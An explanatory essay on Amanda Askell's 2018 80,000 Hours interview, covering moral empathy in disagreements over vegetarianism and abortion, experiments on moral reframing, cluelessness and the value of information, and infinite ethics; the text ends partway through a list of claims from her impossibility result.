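# Amanda Askell's 2018 80,000 Hours interview on moral empathy, the value of information and infinite ethics

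## The 2018 interview and its argument for moral empathy

On 11 September 2018 the 80,000 Hours Podcast released its 42nd episode, in which Robert Wiblin interviewed the philosopher Amanda Askell for 2 hours 46 minutes. Wiblin was director of research at 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on how to do good with their careers. It describes its podcast as "unusually in-depth conversations" about the world's most pressing problems and what listeners can do to solve them. Wiblin and Harris (2018) published the recording, with a transcript and notes, as *Amanda Askell on tackling the ethics of infinity*.

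Askell defended her doctoral thesis at New York University the week before the recording, after about six and a half years in the programme. The thesis was on infinite ethics, the problem of comparing worlds with infinitely many people. She had not accepted a job and told Wiblin she would probably not apply for academic ones that autumn. She joined OpenAI's policy team in November. The conversation covers unforeseeable consequences, the value of trying things to learn from them, infinite ethics, and whether a philosophy doctorate is a good idea. A long middle section is about how people argue over moral questions.

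Effective altruism is the project of using evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible, and the community around that project. Askell separates a thin sense of the phrase, which covers only that aim, from a thick sense, which includes the actual community's beliefs and habits. She finds the thin sense hard to object to but has complaints about the thick one. Consequentialism is the family of moral theories on which the rightness of an act depends only on how good its consequences are. A credence is a person's confidence that a claim is true, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. The expected value of an option is the average value of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. For example, a plan with a 0.5 chance of saving ten lives and a 0.5 chance of saving nobody has an expected value of five lives.

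### Preferences and moral views

Askell's argument about moral disagreement started as a post on her blog about vegetarianism and abortion. She argues that people often completely lack moral empathy, by which she means trying to understand the mindset of someone whose view you reject well enough to see that the issue is a moral one for them and not merely a preference. This is a fairly modest demand, since it doesn't require sharing the other person's feelings or agreeing with them.

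When a relative won't eat meat at a family meal, the others get annoyed. Their annoyance makes sense if vegetarianism is like disliking mushrooms, a fussy taste that one person wants everybody else to work around. But most families would think it rude to groan at a guest who eats only halal food, though the extra work for the cook is about the same. They treat the guest's refusal as a matter of conscience and the relative's as a matter of taste. In their notes, Wiblin and Harris call the vegetarian Becky and add an Uncle Bill at the barbecue, who also gets a groan an hour later when he objects to abortion.

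People often tell someone like Bill that if he doesn't like abortions, he shouldn't have one. Askell asks what happens to that reply if you take Bill at his word. He believes that abortion is murder, and nobody would tell an opponent of murder to settle for not murdering people. The reply works for preferences, since someone who dislikes tattoos can simply not get one. But a belief that some act is murder is a belief about what anyone may do, so the reply assumes that the belief is false. It may well be false, but arguing that means arguing about whether a fetus has the moral standing of a person, which the reply doesn't address.

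Most people will sympathize with one of these two relatives and find the other tiresome, so it helps to include both in the example. The philosopher Dan Moller noticed the same unevenness among professionals. In *Abortion and moral risk* (2011), he recalls that when he presented early versions of the paper, from 2003 onwards, how receptive audiences were varied quite consistently with whether the main example was abortion or vegetarianism, and that the hostility to the abortion version was palpable. Moller is reporting an impression and gives no count, and he allows that something in the arguments themselves might explain the difference. He also suggests another explanation, that many philosophy departments contain too narrow a range of outlooks.

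A person can sympathise with both relatives. A few months before the episode, Ireland voted to repeal its near-total ban on abortion. In Verdict's *The Irish Pro-Choice Vote and Empathy* (2018), a columnist who is pro-choice and an ethical vegan describes feeling empathy for pro-life friends as the exit polls came in. The columnist empathised because, as a vegan, they knew from regular experience what it is like to be aware of violence against beings whose personhood other people dismiss.

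### Contraception and the best possible world

It is harder to assume good faith when an opponent's views seem inconsistent. Many people who oppose abortion also oppose contraception, including contraception that works before fertilisation. They presumably think abortion is much worse, so it seems they should accept a policy that increases contraception and reduces abortions. When they reject it, their critics may conclude that they never sincerely believed abortion was murder.

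Askell has a more charitable explanation, which three possible worlds can illustrate. In the first, nobody uses contraception or has an abortion. In the second, contraception is widespread and abortion is rare. In the third, contraception is scarce and abortion is common. Bill thinks the first is best and the third is worst. If he also thinks that people should advocate whatever the best possible world contains, he will campaign for the first world and refuse to endorse the second, even though he thinks the second is better than the third. Someone who shares his entire ranking could still disagree with him about policy and support the second world, because they think people should advocate the best world they are likely to get.

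Askell notes that some positions in ethics do treat the best possible world as the relevant one, and she thinks they are mistaken. But people can actually debate that, and more calmly than they can debate whether someone secretly hates women. The same reasoning also appears outside the abortion debate. A vegan who won't campaign for bigger cages because there should be no cages at all is reasoning just as Bill does, so a pro-choice vegan and a pro-life Catholic might defend the same principle.

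This diagnosis may not fit most opponents of contraception. Many of them probably don't reason by ranking possible worlds. They think that using contraception is wrong and that one may not promote a wrong to prevent a worse one, so refuting the best-possible-world principle wouldn't change their view. The charitable explanation is therefore a guess, and whoever offers it should check it with the person it describes. Wiblin makes a related point in the episode, that if someone argues from a theological tradition you don't know, you may fail to find a consistent reading only because of your own ignorance. Askell advises researching the other worldview first. She finds people much more willing to talk to someone who can show that they understand a view even though they don't share it.

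Arguing about premises can also require both sides to give something up. *The Sentience Criterion*, an essay on the book *Beating Hearts*, defends the premise that sentience, the ability to have experiences such as pain and pleasure, grounds the most basic rights. On that premise, killing nearly any of the animals that people eat raises a serious moral question, and so does aborting a sentient fetus, but the vast majority of abortions do not. Becky gets most of what she wants from this. Bill gets a little, and would have to drop the claim that being human is what counts.

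### What speakers owe their listeners

So far the listener does all the work. Askell puts at least as much of it on the speaker.

Suppose someone posts a study and remarks that women's choices explain most of the wage gap between men and women. The remark is literally a claim about causes, but many readers will also take the poster to mean that employers are not biased and that nobody needs to change how childcare or parental leave works. Philosophers use the term "implicature" for meaning that a speaker conveys without stating it. A speaker can cancel an implicature, for instance by adding that the finding leaves part of the gap unexplained, or that it shows where help for women should go. Askell objects to people who leave the implication standing and then, when a critic attacks it, avoid defending it by replying that they only stated a fact. She wants speakers either to take responsibility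 for what their words imply or to cancel it.

She has to apply this to herself later in the episode. When Wiblin asks for her most unusual view, she answers that she sees no obvious distinction between prison and corporal punishment, and that she would rather lose her little finger than spend three years in an American prison. She explains that she isn't arguing for cutting off fingers, as her answer might suggest. She thinks corporal punishment is bad, and she wants people to feel the same horror at long prison sentences, which they tend to hear as mere numbers.

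A clarification like that is easier to believe from someone who has said what they care about, so Askell tries to state her values before she makes a contentious claim. A person who wants the poor to flourish and thinks a certain tax is hurting them disagrees with the tax's supporters about means. If that person criticizes the tax without first saying they want the poor to flourish, its supporters may wonder whether they care about the poor at all.

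Askell's rule about proportion applies to the total criticism a person receives. Sometimes she reads a view she thinks is wrong, sees that many people have already told its author how much they hate them, and says nothing, even though she agrees with the critics on the substance. Another voice would only add to the punishment, and people who expect that response stop saying anything controversial. Part of her reason is that the ideas that animals matter, or that foreigners count as much as compatriots, once sounded absurd or unpatriotic. She accepts that people may refuse to engage with some views, but she would like fewer views to be treated that way.

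Askell is often more inclined to criticise how people express a view than the view itself. A careless statement of 300 words can take 2,000 to answer, because the critic has to establish what it says and implies before showing that both are false. Ambiguity even benefits the author, because a smart and conscientious reader who finds fourteen possible meanings in a passage will credit the author with the best one. She suspects this has shaped the history of philosophy, where obscure philosophers attract interpreters because clear ones leave little to interpret.

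One of Askell's complaints about effective altruism in the thick sense is its jargon. She accepts a coined term only if no ordinary phrase will do and the speaker explains it every time. Otherwise it excludes people who are too worried about looking stupid to ask what it means, while confident listeners just ask. Wiblin is harsher and says he assumes by default that vague writers are pulling a scam. Askell distinguishes obscure writing from writing that is merely difficult. An outsider can start to make sense of a terse technical paper by looking up the theorems it cites, but an obscure text stays obscure even to someone who has all the background. She proposes a norm that readers who don't understand a writer fairly quickly have no duty to keep trying.

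### Where charity runs out

That norm is hard to reconcile with the way Askell treats opponents of contraception. Few of them have ever stated the best-possible-world principle, but she used it to credit them with a defensible version of a position that looked incoherent. She doesn't want readers to do this for obscure authors. The conflict is smaller if we distinguish charity about motives from charity about content, since a reader can assume that a writer is honest and still decline to write the argument for them. It also seems fair to expect more clarity from a published author than from an uncle at a barbecue. But plenty of people hold firm moral views that they have never learned to set out, and a norm that lets listeners stop engaging will disadvantage them most.

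The wage-gap rule has a similar problem. Readers who infer a whole set of hidden opinions from the remark about women's choices are not reading it in good faith. Askell recommends telling the poster what their words suggested and letting them clarify before anyone judges their character.

Askell grants that some opponents are insincere, and says that one should assign this possibility some probability. People's conduct can be evidence of insincerity. Critics of the belief that an embryo has full moral status point out that most embryos die naturally, and that hardly anyone treats this as the catastrophe it would be if the belief were true. This is a strong argument against the belief, but weaker evidence of bad faith, because people often fail to follow their principles through. Raising the argument with Bill directly would also do more good than making it about him afterwards.

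A larger gap in the argument is that recognising a view as moral doesn't show that anyone should accommodate it, since defenders of slavery had moral views too. The halal comparison obscures this, because a separate dish takes little effort to provide and because families may defer to religion for reasons that have little to do with morality. If Becky thinks about meat the way Bill thinks about abortion, she wants him to put out the barbecue, not just give her a separate plate. Bill presumably wants a law that would bind women who disagree with him. Both requests are bigger and harder to grant when seen as moral demands. Moral empathy lets the family describe their disagreement accurately, but they still have to decide who is right.

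### Experiments on persuasion

Askell also thinks that assuming good faith is probably slightly more productive, and Wiblin adds that it is highly likely to be more persuasive. Psychologists have tested similar claims about how people behave.

The term "moral empathy gap" was already in use for the inability to comprehend a moral worldview different from one's own, and the gap is easy to observe. Researchers asked 93 American liberals who favoured same-sex marriage to write an argument that would convince conservatives, and promised those who wrote persuasive ones entry to a draw for $50. Coders judged that 74% of the arguments appealed to values that liberals stress, such as fairness. Only 9% appealed to values that conservatives stress more, such as loyalty, and 34% contradicted those values outright. When 84 conservatives tried to persuade liberals that English should be the official language,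 70% argued from conservative values and 8% from liberal ones. The design could not distinguish people who didn't know what would persuade the other side from people who knew but didn't want to say it.

As a remedy, these researchers propose moral reframing, which *Morally Reframed Arguments Can Affect Support for Political Candidates* defines as arguing for one's own position in terms that appeal to the other side's moral values. They gave 261 people from a university alumni pool one of three articles to read, which were an argument for same-sex marriage based on fairness, an argument based on loyalty that presented gay couples as proud and patriotic Americans, and a history of skiing. Among the more conservative readers, support for same-sex marriage on a five-point scale was 0.58 points higher after the loyalty article than after the fairness article, and 0.52 points higher than after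 the skiing article.

Jansson and Strimling (2025), in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, judged the earlier results mixed and ran a broader test. They used Moral Foundations Theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. American participants rated nine moral and political stances on a scale from −100 to 100, then rated the stances again a week later. Before the second rating, one group read no arguments. The other two read a short argument for each stance, based on care or fairness in one group and on loyalty, authority or purity in the other. The analysis covered 375 people. The table gives the average change in agreement.

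| Readers | No argument | Care and fairness | Loyalty, authority and purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatives | −3.5 | +5.7 | +4.5 |
| Liberals | −3.3 | +5.6 | −5.5 |

Compared with the group that read no arguments, the three positive shifts were between 0.44 and 0.54 standard deviations. That is respectable for a few sentences of text, though five or six points is not much on a 200-point scale. As Askell would predict, arguments from premises liberals don't hold did not shift their views. Both kinds of argument shifted conservatives' views, so liberals may need to translate their arguments less than the earlier researchers supposed. Jansson and Strimling collected these data in early 2018, so the late publication date doesn't show whether the pattern has lasted. Their participants also read the arguments alone on a screen, which is quite different from talking to a relative who has studied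 your worldview. The theory used to sort the arguments also has critics. *The Argument and Some Objections*, a set of lecture notes on moral psychology, treats it as a puzzle why reframing seems to work at all if the objections are right.

Changing what people do looks harder. In the refugee experiment in *Moral Foundational Framing and Its Impact on Attitudes and Behaviours*, messages about care and fairness raised people's intention to vote for a pro-refugee candidate, but had no effect on their concern about refugee numbers, their views on refugee policy or their pro-refugee behaviour.

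Treating a dispute as moral may also fail to calm it. People tend to experience their moral convictions as facts that hold for everyone, and political attitudes based on moral convictions are especially hard to change. In one set of experiments, language that stressed the sacredness of an issue made people less open to compromise and more extreme. Askell is asking listeners to recognise a conviction, which is milder than stirring it up in the person who holds it. Still, once the family starts treating Bill's objection as a moral stand, he may be less willing to compromise on contraception than when they only groaned.

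## Unpredictable consequences and the value of information

Becky and Bill disagree about what is wrong, but even people who agree completely about what is good can have no idea which action will bring about more of it. Many of an action's effects are too far in the future to predict, so people can't tell whether those effects make it better or worse than the alternative. Philosophers call this problem cluelessness. Askell thinks part of the answer is to value finding things out much more highly.

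### Effects that cancel in expectation

Suppose a doctor saves a pregnant woman's life. Her child might become a dictator who murders many people, or might save millions. Both outcomes are very unlikely, but the rescue very probably changes who exists in the distant future. Askell explains this with family trees. A person has two parents, four grandparents and eight great-grandparents. Thirty generations back, the tree has about a billion places, more than the number of people alive at the time, so the same people must appear in it many times. Far enough back, anyone with living descendants is an ancestor of everyone alive today. Likewise, if the woman's line survives, everyone alive at some point in the distant future will descend from her, and none of them would have existed if she had died.

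Small acts have this effect too. In her 2016 paper *Cluelessness*, the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves gave the example of stopping to help an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds are enough to change which sperm fertilises the egg. The resulting child spends a lifetime doing things that a different child wouldn't have done.

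Greaves points out that the good and bad effects almost certainly don't cancel out. If an action has many independent effects of equal size, each as likely to be good as bad, their sum behaves like a random walk, and its expected distance from zero grows with the square root of the number of effects. For 10,000 effects, that distance is about 80 times the size of a single effect. So the long-run consequences of helping the old lady, whether good or bad, are probably much larger than the help itself.

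The expected values do cancel, though. For every story in which helping her leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which failing to help her does. If the two stories deserve equal credence, they add nothing to the difference in expected value between helping and walking on, and the only remaining consideration is that she wants to cross the road.

This reasoning relies on the principle of indifference, which says to give possibilities equal credence when you have no more reason to believe one than another. A well-known flaw is that the credence depends on how you divide the possibilities. If all you know is that someone is about to take a book from a shelf, you could divide the possibilities into red and not red and give red a credence of 0.5, or you could list ten colours and give red 0.1. The philosopher James Lenman rejected the cancelling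 argument because of problems like this. Greaves replies that some restricted version of the principle must be right, even if nobody can yet state it, since doctors already rely on one when they interpret medical trials. Her reply seems fair for the old lady, where the stories match detail for detail.

### Effects of unknown sign

Greaves thinks there is a harder problem, which she calls complex cluelessness. It arises when you have some reasons to think one action's unforeseen effects will tend to be better than another's, other reasons to think they will tend to be worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other.

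Her main example is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that gives out insecticide-treated bed nets. The standard estimate of its cost-effectiveness counts the deaths it prevents among children under five. But a child who survives adds one person to the population for perhaps 60 years and may have children too, and falling child mortality also changes how many children other families have. There are serious arguments both that the world is overpopulated and that it is underpopulated. These arguments aren't symmetrical in the way the dictator stories are, so setting the credence at 0.5 isn't justified. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) rejects this distinction between simple and complex cases and concludes that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes.

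One response is to use an imprecise credence, a range such as 0.4 to 0.6, because the evidence doesn't justify any single number. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a donation does 100 units of good directly and also has a population effect worth either +1,000 or −1,000. If the credence that the population effect is good is exactly 0.5, the donation has an expected value of 100. If the credence is the range 0.4 to 0.6, the expected value ranges from −100 to +300, and "choose the highest expected value" no longer gives an answer.

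Imprecise credences need a new decision theory, and Greaves compares three rules. A liberal rule forbids an act only if some alternative is better on every credence in the range, so the donor may give or keep the money. A restrictive rule forbids an act if some alternative is better on even one credence, so the donor may do neither. A supervaluational rule makes it indeterminate which of the two the donor may do. Greaves thinks indeterminacy best explains why these choices feel so uncomfortable, because if both options were permitted, the donor could pick one at random and stop worrying.

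She isn't sure the discomfort deserves an explanation. Choosing a job or deciding whether to have children also involves conflicting reasons that nobody knows how to weigh, and we think something has gone wrong if someone is paralysed by every such choice.

DiGiovanni's *Cluelessness* (2026) reaches the much bleaker conclusion that impartial concern for everyone gives us no justified preference for any action over any other. Many consequences of our actions have never occurred to us, and we understand many others only in rough outline, so he thinks any precise expected value for the whole future is arbitrary. In his view, reasons of other kinds, such as honesty or compassion, still apply. By his account, Greaves and William MacAskill argued in 2025 that unawareness is no worse than ordinary uncertainty, since in both cases we lack information and can still make trade-offs. DiGiovanni replies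 that under ordinary uncertainty we can at least specify the outcomes we are trading off.

Tremlett and Aldred (2026), in *Announcing*, offered up to $50,000 for an essay that would decisively change this debate. A commenter on the announcement objected that every credence is arbitrary if you question its basis far enough, even credences about tomorrow's rain, which people sensibly use anyway. The competition drew 76 essays. *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026) reported that the three judges, including DiGiovanni, awarded smaller prizes but not the large one, because none of the essays had significantly changed their minds.

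The winner, Elliott Thornley, accepted imprecise credences and argued that they still rule some actions out. Suppose the range contains only two credences. Action A is worth 10 on the first and 0 on the second, B is worth 0 on the first and 10 on the second, and C is worth 4 on both. C is never the best option. A coin flip between A and B is worth 5 on both credences, so someone with imprecise credences has a reason to prefer it to C. This refutes the claim that no preference is ever justified. But it doesn't help a donor much, because it doesn't rule out A or B, and as the judge Jesse Clifton remarked, an option can be the best on one credence and terrible on another.

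Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, proposed that preferences should come in degrees. One of his formulas divides the difference between the midpoints of two options' ranges by the sum of their half-widths. In the invented example, the donation has a midpoint of 100 and a half-width of 200, and keeping the money has zero for both, so the donor prefers donating to degree 0.5. But if the credence ranges from 0.3 to 0.6, the midpoint falls to zero and the preference disappears. The answer depends entirely on where the range begins and ends, and Clifton's main worry was that nobody can say where those endpoints are.

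Another approach, called bracketing, is to decide based on the consequences you aren't clueless about. This sounds like common sense and would presumably favour the bed nets. DiGiovanni is pessimistic even about bracketing, because the nets also seem good for some people in the far future and bad for others, and he doesn't know how those benefits and harms balance.

Askell is more optimistic than most of these writers that people can form precise credences about long-run effects, and she treats cluelessness mainly as a practical problem. If she is right, learning about those effects is very valuable. Supporting this claim requires a way to measure the value of learning.

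### What a trial is worth

Decision theorists define the value of information as a difference:

value of information = expected value of the best choice after learning − expected value of the best choice now

Askell applied this idea to charity in a 2017 talk, *The Moral Value of Information*. She started from a complaint by the charity evaluator GiveWell that expected-value calculations don't penalise wild guesses. If you guess that $1,000 of medical research would save two lives, funding it has a higher expected value than ruining a $1,000 suit to rescue one drowning child. Askell argues that when two options have similar expected values, we should usually favour the one with less evidence behind it, though many people draw the opposite conclusion.

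In her example, doctors can't tell two diseases apart, and each patient is equally likely to have either. Drug A adds ten years of life for patients with one disease and does nothing for patients with the other, and drug B does the reverse. Each drug costs $100 and adds an expected five years. Drug C also costs $100, works to some extent on both diseases and adds an expected six years, but researchers have tested it only once.

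Learning about the patient would already help. If a $60 test could identify the disease, a doctor could buy the right drug and get ten years for $160, or 6.25 years per $100, which is slightly better than drug C.

Now suppose there is no test, but drug C adds either 2 years or 10, with equal probability, and a $5,000 trial would show which. A doctor who skips the trial prescribes C and expects 6 years per patient. A doctor who runs it prescribes C if the answer is 10 and A or B if the answer is 2, and so expects 7.5 years, the average of 10 and 5. The trial therefore adds 1.5 years on average for every later patient.

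The $5,000 for the trial would otherwise pay for 50 treatments with drug C, worth 300 expected years. At a gain of 1.5 years per patient, the trial makes up for that loss once 200 later patients benefit. The published version of the talk gives the threshold as 2,000 patients, which doesn't follow from its own numbers. With 2,000 patients, the trial would gain 3,000 years, ten times the number given up, so that threshold would suit a trial costing $50,000. Two editors condensed the talk for publication, and the error may be theirs. The correction helps Askell's case because it means the trial is worthwhile with fewer patients.

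In the interview, Askell makes the stronger claim that an experimental malaria programme could deserve funding even if we expect it to do less good directly than bed nets. We can test this claim with the drug example by changing what drug C might do.

| Drug C adds, with equal probability | Best choice now | Expected years after a trial | Gain per later patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or 10 years | C, 6 years | 7.5 | 1.5 |
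| 1 or 8 years | A or B, 5 years | 6.5 | 1.5 |
| 5.5 or 6.5 years | C, 6 years | 6 | 0 |

In the middle row, drug C gives only 4.5 expected years, so no doctor would prescribe it except to test it. A trial still adds 1.5 years per later patient, because it might reveal that C gives 8. If doctors could learn whether it does by giving C to 30 patients, those patients would lose 15 expected years in total, and the gains to ten later patients would make up the loss. So the stronger claim is correct, at least when someone measures the result and enough people can benefit from it.

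In the bottom row, the information from the trial is worth nothing. Drug C is better than A and B whichever way the trial turns out, so no result would change what the doctor prescribes.

In the book chapter *Evidence neutrality and the moral value of information*, Askell (2019) defends the same conclusion about options with equal expected value, but notes that expected values may often be unequal. Someone who is initially sceptical because most new programmes achieve little may need a lot of positive evidence before expecting any of them to do much good. An untested programme will then rarely match the expected value of a proven one. Exploring it could still be worthwhile, as with the drug that gives 1 or 8 years, but the possible upside has to be large enough to outweigh the expected loss.

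### Resilience and exploration

Two credences can be equal and still differ in how much evidence supports them. Askell compares an untested coin with one that has been flipped a million times and landed heads about half the time. Your credence that the next flip will land heads should be 0.5 for both. Then each coin lands heads five times in a row. Your credence in heads should barely move for the tested coin, but for the untested coin it should rise to about 0.86 if you began by treating every possible bias as equally likely. Askell describes this as a difference in resilience, which is how little you expect a credence to move when new evidence comes in.

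She thinks people often refuse to give a probability because their credence has low resilience. They may have a precise credence but expect to abandon it as soon as they learn a little more, so they don't want to assert it. Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, applies a similar idea to Greaves's harder cases. At Askell's talk *The Moral Value of Information*, someone asked whether a full description of your credences would already include their resilience. She said it would if it included how you expect them to change with new evidence.

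Low resilience isn't enough to make information valuable, however. When drug C gives either 5.5 or 6.5 years, the doctor's credence that it is the weaker version is 0.5, and a trial would move that credence to 0 or 1. The credence is as fragile as when the drug gives 2 or 10 years, but here learning the answer wouldn't change anyone's treatment.

Askell says exploring an option is especially cost-effective under three conditions: the option has high expected value and low resilience, certainty about it would bring large benefits because people could use the answer repeatedly, and getting the information takes few resources and doesn't cause a harmful delay. The second condition excludes the 5.5-or-6.5 case if we count only benefits that come from choosing differently.

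Askell uses "exploring" to mean spending resources mainly to learn, and "exploiting" to mean spending them for the direct good they do. The same donation can be either. Amy gives $100 to a charity that reduces the risk of human extinction because she thinks it does good. Bella gives it $100 to find out how much good it does, so she can decide whether to give more. Carla gives it $100 so that humanity will have more time to discover which causes are best.

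Askell thinks effective altruism met her conditions well in 2017, since the movement was young and its members were uncertain about their causes and planned to spend generations using what they learned. She makes an exception for urgent threats such as nuclear war, where waiting to learn could be disastrous. She proposes, only tentatively, that people explicitly include the value of information when they compare causes, and she rejects a wholesale move to untested projects.

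Askell applies the value of information to politics, defending positive discrimination as a social experiment that a society should try for a long time and drop if it doesn't improve people's lives. Wiblin asks why it shouldn't start small, like most experiments. Askell agrees that small trials could be good, for instance if two universities tried different ways of making their classes more inclusive, but she worries about withholding a policy that probably works from people who would benefit. Her defence also depends on being able to measure the policy's effects, which may be very hard if it runs nationally for decades while many other things change.

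### Bandits whose payoffs change

The standard mathematical model of exploring and exploiting is the multi-armed bandit, which Askell recommends reading about. A gambler faces several slot machines with unknown chances of paying out. Each pull may win money and gives the gambler information about that machine, so the gambler must keep choosing between playing the best machine so far and learning about another.

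If the machines never change and the gambler discounts future winnings at a constant rate, this problem has an exact solution. In the 1970s the statistician John Gittins showed that the gambler can calculate a number for each machine from that machine's record alone, and should always play the machine with the highest number. This number, called the Gittins index, is the chance of paying out that a fully known machine would need to be equally attractive. For a gambler who values each pull at 90% of the one before, an untried machine whose chance of paying out is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 has an index of about 0.70. The gambler should therefore try it before a machine known to pay out 65% of the time, even though its expected rate is only 50%. For a more patient gambler, who values each pull at 99% of the one before, the index is about 0.87. This is Askell's stronger claim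 again, and it shows how much the case for exploring depends on having a long future in which to use the results.

The solution works only if a machine stays the same while nobody is playing it. In a restless bandit, every machine's chance of paying out can change at any time. The gambler's knowledge goes out of date, and a machine the gambler gave up on may have become the best. Its old record is no longer enough to judge it by, and the best move can depend on the state of all the machines together. Computer scientists have proved that the general version of this problem is so hard that an efficient solution almost certainly doesn't exist.

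Askell thinks many real choices are like this, since the good you can do in a field may change drastically as the world changes. She admits she can't offer much practical advice. Her drug example makes exploration look a little more valuable than it is in these cases, because a drug keeps working the same way after the trial is over, while a charity or a policy may not.

### Whether research can reach the far future

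Wiblin objects that we could research the long-run effects of our actions extensively and end up as clueless as we began, because the future is too chaotic. Askell concedes this. She says information about very long-run effects would be especially valuable if we could get it, but looking for it doesn't solve the problem of cluelessness. She is sympathetic to the fallback of making the collapse of civilisation less likely, so that people will still be around to work on these questions. But this also assumes that a longer future is better in expectation, and cluelessness puts that kind of judgement in doubt.

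The invented donation example shows how much her concession matters. Suppose a study could reveal whether the population effect is good or bad. A donor with a credence of 0.5 that it is good expects 100 units from donating now. After the study, the donor would give only if the effect is good, and so expects 550, which makes the study worth 450. If the donor's credence is imprecise, the study is still worth at least 360 across the whole range from 0.4 to 0.6. Even a donor without a decision theory for close cases could therefore see that a cheap enough study is worth funding, but nobody knows how to run one.

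Resilience also isn't a useful guide when it comes to the far future. By Askell's definition, a credence is highly resilient if no available evidence could change it, even if it is based on almost no evidence. Her argument is about options that are both poorly understood and easy to learn about, and the far future meets only the first condition.

In the standard model, free information can't make you worse off in expectation, because you can always ignore it. Galanis, in *The value of information under unawareness*, shows that this guarantee fails for people who are unaware of some possibilities, because they can misread what they learn and make worse choices as a result. *The value of information and the value of awareness* proves that, in a certain sense, the value of information and the value of becoming aware of new possibilities add up to a constant, so the more you stand to gain from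 noticing what you have missed, the less you gain from investigating the possibilities you already have in mind.

dan.pandori (2026), in *The Learning Trap*, defends exploration against this pessimism with computer simulations. Claude Fable 5, an AI model made by Anthropic, wrote the essay and the code, and dan.pandori reproduced the results. In one simulation, agents chose repeatedly among ten projects of unknown value and a safe option worth zero. An agent with imprecise credences that acted only when a project was certain to look better than nothing never acted in 300 runs, and so never learned anything. Another agent had the same credences but picked at random among the options it couldn't rule out. It did as well as an agent with precise credences, because acting taught it which projects were good. In a simulation with a single choice and no feedback, on the other hand, a precise best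 guess did no better than a coin flip.

The essay also compares staying in a familiar field with entering an unfamiliar one. The familiar field yields 1 unit per step. The unfamiliar one either yields 2 per step or causes a single loss of 50, after which the agent returns to the familiar field. With 10 steps left, entering is better only if the chance of success is above 0.84, but with 500 steps left a chance of 0.09 is enough. Someone with a very imprecise credence in success, ranging from 0.15 to 0.9, could therefore be sure that entering is better if enough steps remain.

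DiGiovanni replied that he had never recommended doing nothing, since his claim is that impartial reasons favour neither action nor inaction. He also pointed out that the simulated explorer learns everything it needs from one visit, while real explorers become aware of only some new considerations. To know whether an action is good overall, they would need all the considerations that could reverse the answer. They also don't know how many steps they have left. Dan.pandori granted that DiGiovanni hadn't recommended inaction, and said their remaining disagreement was empirical, about how clueless we are and how hard it is to become less so. He thinks success at short- and medium-term prediction should be some evidence that longer-term prediction is possible, and he asked DiGiovanni what evidence would change his mind.

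## Infinite ethics and moral uncertainty

Cluelessness comes from ignorance, so someone who could foresee every effect of every action wouldn't face it. But if the universe contains infinitely many people, even that person might be unable to say which of two actions is better. Askell's doctoral thesis, *Pareto Principles in Infinite Ethics* (2018), is about this problem, as is the most technical part of the interview.

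### Why totals stop working

Some well-supported cosmology suggests that the universe is infinite. In the standard model, space is infinite if it is flat or negatively curved, unless it has an unusual overall shape, and satellite measurements are strong evidence that the part we can observe is flat. According to the theory of eternal inflation, space also keeps producing new pocket universes forever, and infinitely many of them are hospitable to life. Each pocket may be infinite too, so our actions may affect infinitely many people. The problem arises even if you aren't convinced of any of this. If you have a credence of just 0.001 that the future contains infinite wellbeing, and the rest of your credence is in a finite total, your expected total is still infinite.

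Many ethical theories judge a world at least partly by its total wellbeing. If infinitely many people each have a wellbeing of 1, raising two of them to 2 leaves the total infinite, so by that measure it does no good. The same is true of any other finite benefit, a problem called infinitarian paralysis. If the universe also contains infinite suffering, the total is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

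Askell's reply is to stop judging outcomes by total wellbeing. She imagines lowering the wellbeing of half of those people from 1 to 0. The total is still infinite, though infinitely many people are now worse off, and she doesn't think a good ethical theory could treat that as making no difference. She would rather keep the Pareto principle, under which the world is better if some people are better off and nobody is worse off. This gives the right answer in both cases without adding up anyone's wellbeing, so she thinks paralysis isn't a major problem for anyone who accepts Pareto.

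### Integers and spheres

Pareto, however, can conflict with another principle that seems fair, that two worlds are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of wellbeing. In an example that Askell credits to the philosophers Hamkins and Montero, there is one person at each whole-number level of wellbeing, including the negative ones. If everyone gains 1, the person at 0 moves to 1, the person at −1 moves to 0, and so on. By Pareto, the world is now better, because everyone is better off. But there is still exactly one person at each level, so by the other principle the world is only as good as before. This conflict can't arise with finitely many people, because if everyone gains, the distribution has to change.

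Hamkins and Montero (2000), in *With infinite utility, more needn't be better*, rejected Pareto and kept the principle that a world is as good as any exact copy of its pattern of wellbeing. Lauwers and Vallentyne (2004), in *Infinite Utilitarianism*, defended Pareto against them, and so does Askell. She compares being better than something with being next to something. A house next to a school isn't next to an exact copy of that school on the other side of the universe. Whether one thing is better than another also depends on how the two are related, as well as on what each is like. The two integer worlds look the same if you describe them separately, but they contain the same people, and each person has more wellbeing in the second.

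Another question is whether to add up wellbeing by year or by life. If five people each have 10 units of wellbeing a year for 50 years, you can count 50 units a year for 50 years or 500 units a life for five lives, and you get 2,500 either way. The philosopher James Cain invented a case where the two methods give different results. Infinitely many immortal people are spread through space, all of them happy. A sphere of suffering one foot across appears and grows by a foot a year, and everyone it reaches is miserable forever after. At any time, finitely many people are suffering and infinitely many are happy, so the world looks wonderful. But every person has a finite period of happiness followed by an eternity of misery, so if you add up lives, the world is terrible. If a sphere of happiness grows among miserable people instead, both results are reversed.

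Askell thinks people matter more than times, but value is harder to add up across people because they have no natural order. Suppose that moving from one world to another benefits infinitely many people by 1 and harms infinitely many others by 1. The running total rises forever if you count two winners for every loser, and falls forever if you count two losers for every winner. You could say that a world is better only if it comes out ahead in every possible order, but this rarely happens.

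### Five claims that can't all be true

Askell set out to solve these problems and kept hitting the same obstacle, until she suspected that she had an impossibility result. Her thesis shows that these five claims can't all be true:

- Transitivity: if one world is at least as good as a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third.
- Pareto: if two worlds contain the same people, and some are better off in one of them and nobody is worse off, that world is better.
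- Permutation: for any pair of worlds, there is another pair exactly like it in which different people fill the roles.
- Qualitativeness: whether one world is at least as good as another doesn't depend on which particular people fill the roles.
- Minimal completeness: it isn't incredibly rare for one infinite world to be at least as good as another.

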